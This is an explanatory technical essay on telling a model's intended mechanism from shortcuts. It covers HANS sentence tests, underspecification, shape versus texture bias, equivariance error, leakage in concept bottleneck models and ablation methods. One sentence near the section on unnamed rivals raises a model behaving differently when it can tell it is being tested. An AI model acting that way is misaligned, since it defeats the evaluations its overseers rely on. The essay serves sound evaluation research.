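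A developer who cares about the mechanism should therefore compare more than test scores. For the skin-lesion classifier, they could train ten models with the concept bottleneck and ten without, then measure how much each model's risk estimate changes when they add a ruler to the picture. If the ruler had almost no effect on nine of the ten bottleneck models but a large effect on most of the models without a bottleneck, that would be good evidence that the bottleneck helps. But the tenth bottleneck model would still use the ruler, and it may have the best test score.

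## Test inputs on which the intended mechanism and a shortcut disagree

A developer can find the one bottleneck model in ten that still uses the ruler by testing all ten on pictures where the ruler and the lesion suggest different diagnoses. The ordinary test set may contain few such pictures, so the developer has to find or make them. The trace record lists the likely alternatives to the intended mechanism and what each predicts, so the developer can choose inputs on which the predictions differ. Each model's answers then show which mechanism it behaves like, if any.

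### Sentences on which a shortcut fails

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. Ideally it would work this out from the grammar, which determines who did what to whom. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were using three shortcuts instead. They built a test set called HANS, which includes sentences on which these shortcuts fail:

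| Shortcut | Answers "yes" if the second sentence... | A pair on which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | uses only words from the first | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | is an unbroken stretch of the first | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | is a complete grammatical unit of the first | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" |

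HANS also contains pairs on which the shortcuts give the right answer. Without them, a model that always answered "no" would get a perfect score. A model that uses a shortcut should do very well on these pairs and very badly on the rest.

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) used HANS to compare 100 training runs. Each run took the same pretrained copy of BERT, an early Google language model, and trained that copy further on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the final layer.

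| Test | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard MNLI test | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, overlap shortcut gives the right answer | 93% | 96% | 98% |
| HANS, overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| – of these, subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| – of these, passive sentences | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The low scores are good evidence of a shortcut. A model guessing at random would get about half the pairs right, since HANS has only two possible answers, but some runs got every swapped pair wrong. The high scores are much weaker evidence for the intended mechanism, because even the best run got only 66% of the swapped pairs right and no run could handle the passives.

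The differences between runs also appear in their weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes how Juneja and colleagues grouped the 100 runs by whether a path connects their weights without the error rising. This gave essentially the same two groups as sorting the runs by score on the overlap pairs.

### Underspecification

A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, the number of infections grows at a rate of

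β − 1/D

where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is how long that person stays infectious. A disease with β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 days grows at a rate of 0.2 per day, and so does one with β = 0.7 and D = 2. Early case counts can't distinguish them. But in the model, the first disease peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with less than 5%.

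D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict between the data and the developer's aim. As an example of such a conflict, they cite a network that relied on surgical ink around skin lesions. The ink reflected the judgement of a doctor who may have used information missing from the picture, so the most accurate model for that data set would use the ink. Every training run would tend to have the same fault, and the developer would need to change the data or the design. If the procedure is underspecified, some runs may already work as intended, and the developer can find them with a good test.

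To look for underspecification in image classifiers, the team trained 50 networks of a common convolutional design, ResNet-50, with different random seeds. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the networks averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of these photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the original photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

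The team also used ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. Two of the networks disagreed on 51% of its pictures, compared with 25% of ImageNet pictures from the same categories. Some of this increase is expected because accuracy on ObjectNet was only 26%, and two wrong answers can easily differ. But some networks performed better than others by more than chance would explain. Neither test targeted a particular shortcut, so the results show that the networks differ but not which mechanisms they use.

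Another of the team's tests did target a shortcut. They trained 100 BERT models to rate how similar two sentences are. For each of several professions, they measured how much closer each model rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking". The correlation between this difference and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. All the models did about equally well on the ordinary test, so a developer who wanted to avoid the stereotype could have chosen a model with a weaker correlation and lost little performance on that test.

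### Shape or texture?

Inputs that should distinguish two mechanisms may fail to do so in practice. The best-known example comes from a dispute about whether image classifiers recognise objects by shape or by texture.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, first tried silhouettes and line drawings, which have almost no texture. Networks did much worse on these than people did, but perhaps only because the drawings looked so unlike the photographs in training. The team therefore used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images with conflicting cues, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They scored the answers as

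shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

and ignored answers that matched neither. People had a shape bias of 95.9% and a standard ResNet-50 had one of 22.1%. When the team trained the same design on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, its shape bias rose to 81%, so the architecture alone doesn't determine the preference.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) found three faults in the test. The texture cues often included parts of the object's outline. They also covered the background, which gave the texture category more of the image. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards the shape category.

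Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy a network kept. They smoothed away fine detail to reduce texture. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a 3 × 3 grid for overall shape and a 6 × 6 grid for local shape.

| Share of original accuracy kept | People | Standard ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with modern training |
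|---|---|---|---|
| Texture reduced | 98% | 80% | 87% |
| Overall shape disrupted | 97% | 83% | 94% |
| Local shape disrupted | 76% | 28% | 62% |

They concluded that these networks mostly rely on local shape. The results show that a standard ResNet-50 can recognise most objects with much less texture. But the comparison between cues isn't fair, because by the team's own measures smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling on a 6 × 6 grid left only about 18% of the shape. The network may have lost more accuracy under shuffling simply because shuffling removed more of the shape than smoothing removed of the texture. Shuffling also creates artificial edges. The team notes that some modern training methods alter pictures in similar ways, which could make networks trained with them look less dependent on shape.

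The two studies also measure different things. A network could classify images by texture whenever the cues conflict and still recognize objects by shape when texture is weak. The studies define texture differently, too. Geirhos and colleagues count many bottles side by side as a texture, though each bottle has a shape.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds that the shape bias formula does not show how well a network recognises either cue. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20%. The paper also found that people often disagreed about which texture a cue-conflict image showed. Its replacement test uses separate images for each cue, with ten categories that people recognise by shape and ten that they recognise by texture. For each image, a network scores 1 divided by the rank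 it gives the right answer, so a right answer ranked second scores 0.5. The texture score made up 0.49 of the standard ResNet-50's total, compared with a texture preference of 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

This test shows more clearly what a network can recognise, but it no longer shows which cue the network follows when the two conflict. The balance between the two scores also depends on which categories the team chose. The team defends the new test partly by noting that it gave the results they expected for various training methods, which is weak support when those expectations are in question.

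A developer should therefore choose the test to fit the requirement. If a skin-lesion model must still work when there is no ruler, the developer should remove rulers from the test images and measure how much accuracy drops. If a ruler must never outweigh the lesion, the developer needs images in which the two point to different diagnoses.

### Fine-tuning a model to see how it extrapolates

Another way to tell mechanisms apart is to train a model on a little new data and see how it extrapolates to other inputs. Vafa and colleagues call their version an inductive bias probe. It starts by specifying the state, which is the information the model should use. In their example, a walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions. The moves "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state.

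The team randomly labels each state 0 or 1, fine-tunes the model on 100 labelled sequences, and records its predictions for other sequences. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels and calculate two quantities:

R-IB = probability of the same prediction for two sequences in the same state

D-IB = 1 − probability of the same prediction for two sequences in different states

On both R-IB and D-IB, 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A model that gives every sequence the same label has a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero. A transformer trained on the walker's moves always predicted a legal next move, yet it scored only 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB.

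For the planetary-orbit transformer, the state consisted of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The model predicted orbits almost perfectly (a fit above 0.9999), but after fine-tuning on simple functions of the state, it often made different predictions for similar states and similar predictions for very different ones. When the team searched for a formula matching the model's law of gravity, they got a different nonsensical one for each of five samples of solar systems, such as cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which depends on a mass but not on distance. The search itself worked, since it found Newton's law all five times when they gave a simple predictor the true state.

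This is strong evidence that the model doesn't extrapolate as Newtonian mechanics would, but it doesn't show what the model does instead. Liu and colleagues attribute part of the failure to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn which bins were close together. A linear formula recovered the coordinates only roughly from the network's internal values for the bins (a fit of 0.86), and a network can't calculate distances or gravity without accurate positions. However, the network might have stored the positions in a form that a linear formula can't recover. Liu and colleagues' networks that fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, suggest that a model can fail a test for Newton's method and still have a coherent method of its own.

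Vafa and colleagues identified a likely shortcut in models trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The models seemed to group together boards that allow the same next moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards whose legal moves differed. When the team fine-tuned a model to draw the board, the model often drew a wrong board that had the right legal moves.

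The Othello results also show that a model can score low on the probe and still have learned something useful about the board. The pretrained transformer scored 0.70 on R-IB and 0.62 on D-IB, while one with random starting weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. Yet when the two were trained to tell which player had more pieces, the pretrained model reached 96% accuracy and the other 75%. The probe also measures what a model tends to learn next, which may differ from the mechanism it used for its original task.

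### Measuring a symmetry that the architecture should provide

Some requirements state how a model's answers to two inputs should be related. For example, when an object moves slightly, a classifier should give it the same label, and a network that outlines objects should move the outline with it. Both are cases of equivariance, which means that transforming a network's input has the same effect as applying the matching transformation to its output. For the classifier, the matching transformation leaves the output unchanged.

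Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measure how far a network departs from this. The Lie derivative is the rate at which the output changes as the transformation begins, after undoing any change the output should show. For a classifier f and a shift of the image by a distance t, it is

Lf(x) = d/dt f(x shifted by t), at t = 0

The local equivariance error is the average of ‖Lf(x)‖² over many images, divided by the number of outputs. If a classifier has two outputs that change by 0.3 and −0.1 per pixel on an image, that image contributes (0.09 + 0.01) ÷ 2 = 0.05. A classifier whose outputs didn't depend on its input would have zero equivariance error, so the measure is meaningful only alongside accuracy.

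In a study of 410 image classifiers, convolutional networks were no more consistent under small shifts than transformers and other designs of similar accuracy, despite their sliding filters. Larger models, more data and better training often reduced the inconsistency more than an architectural change intended to reduce it.

The main cause of the errors seems to be aliasing, in which patterns too fine for an image's grid appear as coarser ones. Nine waves sampled at ten evenly spaced points look the same as one wave running the other way, so when the real pattern moves right, the sampled one can appear to move left. Convolutional networks cause aliasing when they shrink an image between layers, and functions such as ReLU cause it in almost every design. A developer who tests only whole-pixel shifts will miss this problem.

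The errors were larger on test images than on training images, and larger still on unfamiliar medical images. This was about equally true of convolutional networks and transformers. The measure covers only very small shifts of the tested images, though the team found similar trends with shifts of up to ten pixels. Developers can adapt the measure to other symmetries. *Local Equivariance Error-Based Metrics for Evaluating Sampling-Frequency-Independent Property of Neural Network* (2025) applies it to networks that should work the same way at different sampling frequencies.

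### Rivals that nobody named

A model that passes HANS hasn't relied on any one of the three shortcuts throughout the test, but it could have used a fourth, like the third network in the two-feature example. The same objection applies to every test in this section that starts from a list of rival mechanisms.

The best reply is that passing a test rules out every mechanism that would fail it, not only the shortcuts it was designed to detect. Suppose a model answers "yes" only if the words of the second sentence appear in the same order in the first. This rule isn't one of the three shortcuts, and it gets all the swapped pairs right. But it wrongly answers "no" for "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors", a pair that HANS includes because the overlap shortcut gets it right.

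Random sampling can make this reply more precise. Suppose a developer defines a range of edits to skin-lesion pictures, such as adding any kind of ruler in any position, and draws 300 edited pictures at random. Even if the developer doesn't know what mechanism the model uses, a mechanism that fails on at least 1% of that range has at most about a 5% chance of passing all 300, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

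These tests work only for the range of inputs the developer sampled, and only if the model behaves the same way when it can tell it is being tested. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect eye disease from photographs of the retina, using four types of camera. Two of the models gave similarly reliable probabilities for all four types, but their reliability differed clearly on a fifth. More pictures from the first four might never have revealed this difference. Comparing several training runs on data from a new source can show a developer where to look for a shortcut they haven't identified, unless all the runs share it.

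## Finding routes around a built-in bottleneck

A developer who can't list every shortcut in advance may prefer a design that leaves no room for one. The best-known attempt is the concept bottleneck. A first network, g, gives each of several named concepts a value for the input x, and a second network or formula, f, calculates the answer from those values alone:

ŷ = f(g(x))

The design got its name from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), which used it to grade arthritis, among other tasks. For arthritis, g detects signs such as bone spurs, and f computes a grade from them. A doctor can check the signs g detected, correct any that are wrong, and have f recalculate the grade. The bottleneck models were about as accurate as ordinary networks.

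Because the answer is computed from the concept values alone, two images with exactly the same values always get the same answer. But two images that agree on every concept can still have different values. "Bone spurs present" is either true or false, whereas a network usually stores it as a 32-bit number, which can take about four billion values. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that training rewards g for making each concept readable from its value, but doesn't penalise any other information the value contains. In the worst case, a single value could encode the whole image. Leakage is any information that reaches f through these values without being part of the concept.

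How much of it f learns to use depends partly on the training procedure. In joint training, g and f learn together from a loss that combines concept errors with answer errors. In sequential training, the developer trains g on the concept labels, freezes it, and then trains f on g's outputs. In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels and receives g's outputs only once the model is in use.

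### Good answers from useless concepts

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained bottlenecks that had only one concept. Their data were 36,369 knee x-rays with ten clinical signs. A single sign gives limited information about the grade, so these models should have done badly. For comparison, the team also calculated the grade from the true value of the same sign. The table gives the typical error in the grade, so lower is better:

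| Source of the concept values | One sign (range over the ten) | All ten signs |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |

With only the tenth sign, the jointly trained model had an error of 0.44, almost as low as with all ten, while predicting the grade from that sign's true value gave an error of 0.80. Most of the model's information about the grade must therefore have come from something other than the sign. The models trained in separate stages had about the same error as predictions from the true values, which suggested that separate training might solve the problem.

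Training the concept predictor g without reference to the task doesn't stop the task predictor f from using information beyond the intended concepts. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. The task was to say whether a digit is odd or even, and the only two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The team removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were false for every image and couldn't help. They trained g first, then trained f on g's outputs. f got 69% of the answers right instead of the expected 50%.

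This happens because g outputs probabilities. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so g might output 0.02 for a 9 and 0.001 for a 0. Both values mean "not a 4", but f can learn that the larger one tends to go with odd digits. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) reports 67.3% accuracy with probabilities in a version without 3s and 4s. Accuracy fell to 50.5% when they rounded each probability to 0 or 1.

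Concepts can also carry information about one another. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' experiments, the label was positive if at least two of three independent random numbers were positive. The bottleneck had concepts for the signs of only two of the numbers. When those two signs agree, the label is certain, but when they differ, it could be either. The team measured how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model given only the two true signs can score at most 0.875, but the jointly trained bottleneck scored 0.999. Each of its two concept values also predicted the missing third sign with a score of about 0.75. Even when the bottleneck had all three concepts, their values still carried some information about one another.

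### Side channels and reversed order

Some designs let information bypass the concepts. Developers may add a side channel on purpose because their list of concepts is too short for the task. The formula then becomes f(g(x), ψ(x)), where ψ(x) is an unrestricted summary of the image. Less obviously, concept embedding models represent each concept by a list of learned numbers, which can hold much more other information than a single probability.

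Many bottleneck studies use CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, where a different route is possible. The concept labels are usually the same for every bird of a species, so a network could identify the species first and infer its wing colour and bill shape from that, and f would then convert these concepts back into the species. The model would be inferring concepts from species, the reverse of the intended order, even if every concept value matched its label exactly and carried no extra information.

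In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) tested six designs on synthetic pictures of birds with one attribute changed. The models recognised the new attribute only 28–34% of the time, which is worse than chance, although the same designs labelled concepts in ordinary photographs with up to 96% accuracy. This fits the idea that the models had memorised a set of concepts for each species.

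### Measuring the extra information

One common measure, concept-to-label leakage, compares how much the predicted concept and the true concept reveal about the answer. For a predicted concept c, its true value c* and the label y, it is

CTL = max(0, I(c, y)/H(y) − I(c*, y)/H(y))

H(y) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and I(c, y) is how much knowing c reduces that uncertainty. A model's score is the average over its concepts.

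Suppose a skin-lesion model has a single concept, "irregular border", and a developer tests it on eight pictures, of which four show malignant lesions:

| Border score | True border | Ruler in picture | Pictures | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Irregular | Yes | 3 | Malignant |
| 0.7 | Irregular | No | 1 | Benign |
| 0.3 | Regular | Yes | 1 | Malignant |
| 0.1 | Regular | No | 3 | Benign |

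The scores match the true borders in every picture when rounded to 0 or 1, so concept accuracy is 100%. Half the lesions are malignant, so H(y) is 1 bit. Three of the four lesions with irregular borders are malignant, as is one of the four with regular borders. Knowing the true border therefore removes 0.189 bits of uncertainty about the diagnosis and leaves 0.811. Knowing the exact score removes the full 1 bit, because each of the four score values occurs with only one diagnosis. The leakage is 1 − 0.189 = 0.811.

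A flexible f that uses the scores can diagnose all eight lesions correctly, while the best rule based on the true border diagnoses six correctly. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) define leakage as the gain in accuracy over the best possible predictor that uses the true concepts. Here, that gain is 25 percentage points.

Inter-concept leakage applies the same idea to pairs of concepts. It occurs when a concept's predicted value carries more information about another concept than its true value does, that is, when I(cᵢ, cⱼ*) > I(cᵢ*, cⱼ*). In the experiment with three random numbers, the true signs were independent, so the right-hand side was zero and any ability to predict one sign from another's predicted value was leakage.

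The CTL formula compares only amounts of information, so it can miss a concept score that detects the wrong feature. Suppose the border score actually detects pen marks, and that pen marks and irregular borders each appear on three of the four malignant lesions and one of the four benign ones. Both terms are then 0.189 and the leakage is zero, although the score has nothing to do with the border. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) instead measures what the predicted concepts still reveal about the label when the true ones are already known, I(y; c | c*). If two of the malignant lesions have both signs and two of the benign ones have neither, this comes to 0.31 bits. In practice, developers have to estimate this quantity by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together. The result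 depends on the type of classifier, and some of the paper's estimates were below zero, which is impossible for the true quantity.

Averaging over single concepts can also hide leakage that is spread across many concepts. Forty concepts could each reveal slightly too much and together identify the answer. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) addresses this by ordering the concepts from least to most relevant and training simple classifiers on growing sets of them. If a classifier does better with predicted concepts than with the true values of the same concepts, the difference counts as leakage.

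### Shuffling and substitution

Two other tests measure only accuracy. Both shuffle the concepts to make them meaningless, so accuracy should fall to chance. In the first, the developer shuffles the concept labels among the images before training. If the model still beats chance, it has found some other source of information, through leakage or a side channel. In the second, the developer takes a trained model and gives f the concept values of a different image. Any leaked information moves with the values, so accuracy will fall to chance even when the concepts leak, and the test reveals only side channels.

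Substitution replaces the predicted concepts with the true ones. If f uses the concepts as intended, accuracy should stay the same or rise. In the eight-picture example, it would probably fall from 100% to 75%, since f would treat 1 like 0.9 and 0 like 0.1. Park (2026) used both shuffling and substitution in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, on image collections with 10 and 100 classes, where chance accuracy is 10% and 1% respectively. Park found no leakage in a design with binary concepts.

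Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, built a test case in which they knew the right answer. They drew robots of two invented types and wrote the rule that determines a robot's type from its body parts. They then trained four designs, some on the concepts in the rule and others on concepts that another AI model had labelled automatically. The table gives the share of robots each design classified correctly, before and after the team corrected concepts that the model was unsure of:

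| Design | Rule's concepts: none corrected | All corrected | Automatic labels: none corrected | Up to one corrected | All corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 84.5% | 92.0% | 71.9% | 60.8% | 53.6% |
| Concept embeddings | 84.2% | 89.2% | 84.8% | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| Probabilistic concepts | 86.8% | 90.2% | 82.1% | 81.8% | 73.8% |
| Energy-based (ECBM) | 87.3% | 91.0% | 83.8% | 66.2% | 72.9% |

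With the rule's own concepts, correcting all of them helped every design. With automatic labels, corrections left the standard model little better than chance. Bad labels could have caused this, so the team also tried rounding the models' concept probabilities to 0 or 1. Rounding doesn't change a model's answer about any concept, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount. The team concluded that the models relied on information beyond the concepts, which any correction removes. Rounding is a particularly useful version of the test because it needs no true concept labels.

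The substitution test shows little about the concept-embedding model, which stayed at 84.8%, because the team had to correct concepts for only about 5% of its robots.

### A model that doesn't need its concepts

Low leakage doesn't show that a model uses its concepts. ECBM, the energy-based model, detects the concepts from an encoding of the image, and it also predicts the label from that same encoding until somebody corrects a concept. The formulas for concept-to-label and inter-concept leakage measure only the information in the concept values. A model built this way would score zero on both if its concept values contained no extra information, even though its label didn't depend on those values.

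Correcting a model's concepts can reveal that it bypasses them, because a correction makes the model use them. On the automatically labelled concepts, correcting at most one concept per robot lowered ECBM's accuracy by almost 18 points. Even with the rule's own concepts, one correction reduced accuracy from 87.3% to 85.0%, and only correcting all of them raised it to 91.0%. A doctor who agreed with ECBM's concepts would have learned little about how it reached its answer.

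Leakage measures therefore need a companion test of whether the answer depends on the concepts at all. Much of that work can happen before training, because an engineer can trace the path from image to label in the hand-written code and find any side channel. Leakage through the concept values depends on the weights, so only tests on the trained model can reveal it.

### Repairs and what they cost

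Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 removes most of the spare room. Alshami and colleagues found almost no concept-to-label leakage in three designs with binary concepts, and consistently more in three with continuous values. But the binary designs were sometimes much less accurate:

| Image collection | Binary concepts | Continuous concepts | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
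| Pascal-Part (objects and their parts) | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
| PartImageNet (objects and their parts) | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 classes. A model trained on the true concepts classified only about 12% of images correctly, so the binary designs lost little accuracy that the concepts could have provided. The standard continuous design labelled the concepts with 99% accuracy and classified 71% of images correctly. By Kalampalikis and colleagues' definition, about 59 of those 71 percentage points are leakage. A developer who saw only the two accuracy figures would have thought the bottleneck was excellent.

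When the concepts are more informative, binary values can reduce accuracy very little. In Park's experiments, they lowered it from 67.5% to 67.3% on birds and from 39.3% to 38.0% on a collection with 100 classes and 892 concepts. Park's own design, which also keeps the concepts binary but learns which ones tend to occur together, reached 72.4% on the birds.

However, a bottleneck of binary values can still let through a lot of information. Twenty of them can distinguish about a million combinations, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless binary concepts captured more about the digits than they had expected. Rounding also doesn't control which parts of the image g uses. If a ruler in the image raises the border score from 0.4 to 0.6, the rounded value changes from "regular" to "irregular", and f receives the wrong binary value. Alshami and colleagues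 measured how much of the visual evidence for a concept came from the part of the image that shows it. For binary designs, this was around 40% on birds, 16% on PartImageNet and 5% on Pascal-Part. These figures depend on the method used to locate the evidence, but every method gave lower scores on the two object-part datasets than on the birds.

Rounding also discards the model's uncertainty, which may be useful. Lockhart and colleagues ran g many times with random units switched off, rounded the result each time and took the average. On artificial data where uncertainty about the concept helped predict the answer, this raised accuracy from 51.9% to 95.2%, while accuracy on the parity task stayed at chance. Lockhart and colleagues wanted f to have this information, but the CTL formula would count it as leakage, so whether the gain is legitimate depends on how leakage is defined.

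Information bottleneck training keeps continuous concept values but penalises extra information in them. For each concept, Almudévar and colleagues choose a target, such as +3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent, and add the squared distance from the target to the loss. If every image with a regular border gets a value near −3, those values have little room to carry information about rulers. In Alshami and colleagues' comparison, this design was the most accurate of the six on birds and Pascal-Part, at 74% and 83%, but its concept accuracy was only 72% and 77%, compared with 95% or more for the others. It also classified 72% of PartImageNet correctly, so it must still have been passing on far more information than the 40 concepts.

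Training f and g independently is an easier precaution. Because f is trained without g's probabilities, it can't learn a code hidden in them. On the knee x-rays, this raised the error with all ten signs only from 0.42 to 0.44. A hand-written f can't learn such a code either. Skirzyński and colleagues note that in some software for AI agents, a language model already answers fixed questions about a situation and a rule turns the answers into a decision, such as whether an agent may take its next action. The language model may still base its answers on the wrong evidence, though. Written reasoning is a looser bottleneck because it has far more room for extra information than a list of fixed answers.

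### Whether leakage is always a fault

Most of this research treats leakage as something to eliminate. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that this is a mistake when the list of concepts is incomplete, as it usually is. If nobody labelled "scales", a leak-free model may be unable to recognise reptiles, and it can't explain the missing part of the answer either. He calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and correcting its concepts still improves its answers. To encourage this, he trains the model to answer well when all of its concepts have their true values.

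The results on robots partly support him. When the training data lacked some types of foot, the standard bottleneck classified 77.6% of the robots correctly and the concept-embedding model 85.8%. But an ordinary network reached 88%, and none of the four designs beat it even after the team corrected every concept. The embeddings did contain the shape of the unfamiliar feet, and a classifier trained on those robots could identify it from the embeddings with 99% accuracy. But the concept-embedding model had learned from other feet and made little use of this information.

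A more serious difficulty is that correcting only some of a model's concepts can make its output worse, even if the corrections are accurate (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026, *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*). A model may have hundreds of concepts, and a person will usually correct only a few. Suppose f adds the border and colour scores, and g has made the border score 0.2 too high and the colour score 0.2 too low. The errors cancel, so the total is right. If a doctor accurately corrects only the border score, the total becomes 0.2 too low.

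Espinosa Zarlenga had proposed two conditions for benign leakage. The side channel should contain everything the image reveals about the answer beyond the concepts, and the information about each concept should stay in that concept's own value. Verghese and colleagues proved that a model can satisfy the second condition exactly and the first arbitrarily closely, while correcting its concepts still increases its error by any chosen amount. In their experiments, training for the case where every concept is correct didn't reliably prevent harm from correcting only some of them. Penalizing the model whenever one more correction increased its error made such harm much rarer and smaller, with little effect on accuracy.

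This debate is mainly about accuracy and human correction. Espinosa Zarlenga considers the worry about shortcuts legitimate but sets it aside because shortcuts affect neural networks in general. That is a fair limit for his argument, but the same worry may be why a developer chose a bottleneck. Leakage that improves accuracy on the usual test data could carry a missing concept, such as "scales", or a shortcut, such as a ruler, and the accuracy figure is the same either way.

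A safety requirement should therefore specify what may influence the answer. "The model shall have low leakage" is too vague, since a model that ignores its concepts could meet it. If the purpose is to let a doctor correct mistakes, some leakage may be acceptable, and the developer should test corrections of one or a few concepts as well as all of them. If the answer must depend only on the listed concepts, as in the trace record for the skin-lesion classifier, useful leakage violates the requirement as much as harmful leakage. When that restriction makes the model too inaccurate, the developer can ask doctors for more concepts, or openly add a side channel and limit its effect in the code, for instance to a change of at most 0.05 in the risk. If rulers must not affect the answer, the developer still has to test this by adding rulers to the pictures, whatever the leakage score.

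## Intervening on the internal variable the design was meant to create

A concept bottleneck gives a variable such as the border score a fixed place in the network, so a developer can read it, correct it and see how the risk changes. Most networks have no such place, so a developer who hoped training would create a certain variable has to look for it among thousands of internal values, usually with a probe.

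But a probe may also find information that the model doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine giving a language model an extra unit that is −1 when a sentence's subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The unit has no outgoing connections, so adding it never changes the model's output, but a probe could still read the subject's gender from it perfectly.

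Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained BERT to judge how pairs of sentences such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread" relate to each other. Using probes, they could decode the relation between the two object phrases at nearly every place they checked. But at only a few of those places, changing the values affected the answer as changing that relation should.

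### Three ways to blank out a value

Ablation removes an internal value to test how the answers change. A network can't run with a value missing, so the developer has to replace it, and the choice of replacement can change the result.

Zero ablation sets the value to 0. If a unit outputs 5 for every input, its output carries no information about the input. But the later layers learned their weights with that 5 present, so setting it to 0 could disrupt every answer.

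Mean ablation replaces a unit's value with its average over many inputs. A unit that is always 5 stays at 5, so nothing changes, which is the right result. But the average may be a value that no input produces. Suppose a unit is −1 for half the inputs and +1 for the rest, and the next layer uses only its square. The square is always 1, so the sign doesn't affect the answer. Mean ablation sets the unit to 0, which makes the square 0 and may still change the answer.

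Counterfactual ablation replaces a variable's value with the value from a run on another input, so the inserted value is one that occurs in practice. However, this removes only information that differs between the two inputs. If both inputs are photographs that contain a ruler, swapping the values that represent the ruler has no effect, even in a model that depends on rulers. The inserted value may also never occur together with the other values in the network.

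One precaution is to try all three kinds of replacement. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six language models with 24 to 123 billion weights. For each of 46 tasks, they selected the 0.1% of neurons that seemed most important and replaced their values with those from an alternative version of the problem. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain, such as formal or social reasoning, and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains. Mean and zero ablation gave similar results, so the pattern probably doesn't depend on the choice of replacement.

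These ablations show that the neurons matter, but not what they compute. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role, and warn that even relevance can be hard to judge. Suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song because the change also disturbs other regions, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover their song. Ablating part of a network can instead understate that part's contribution if backup components take over.

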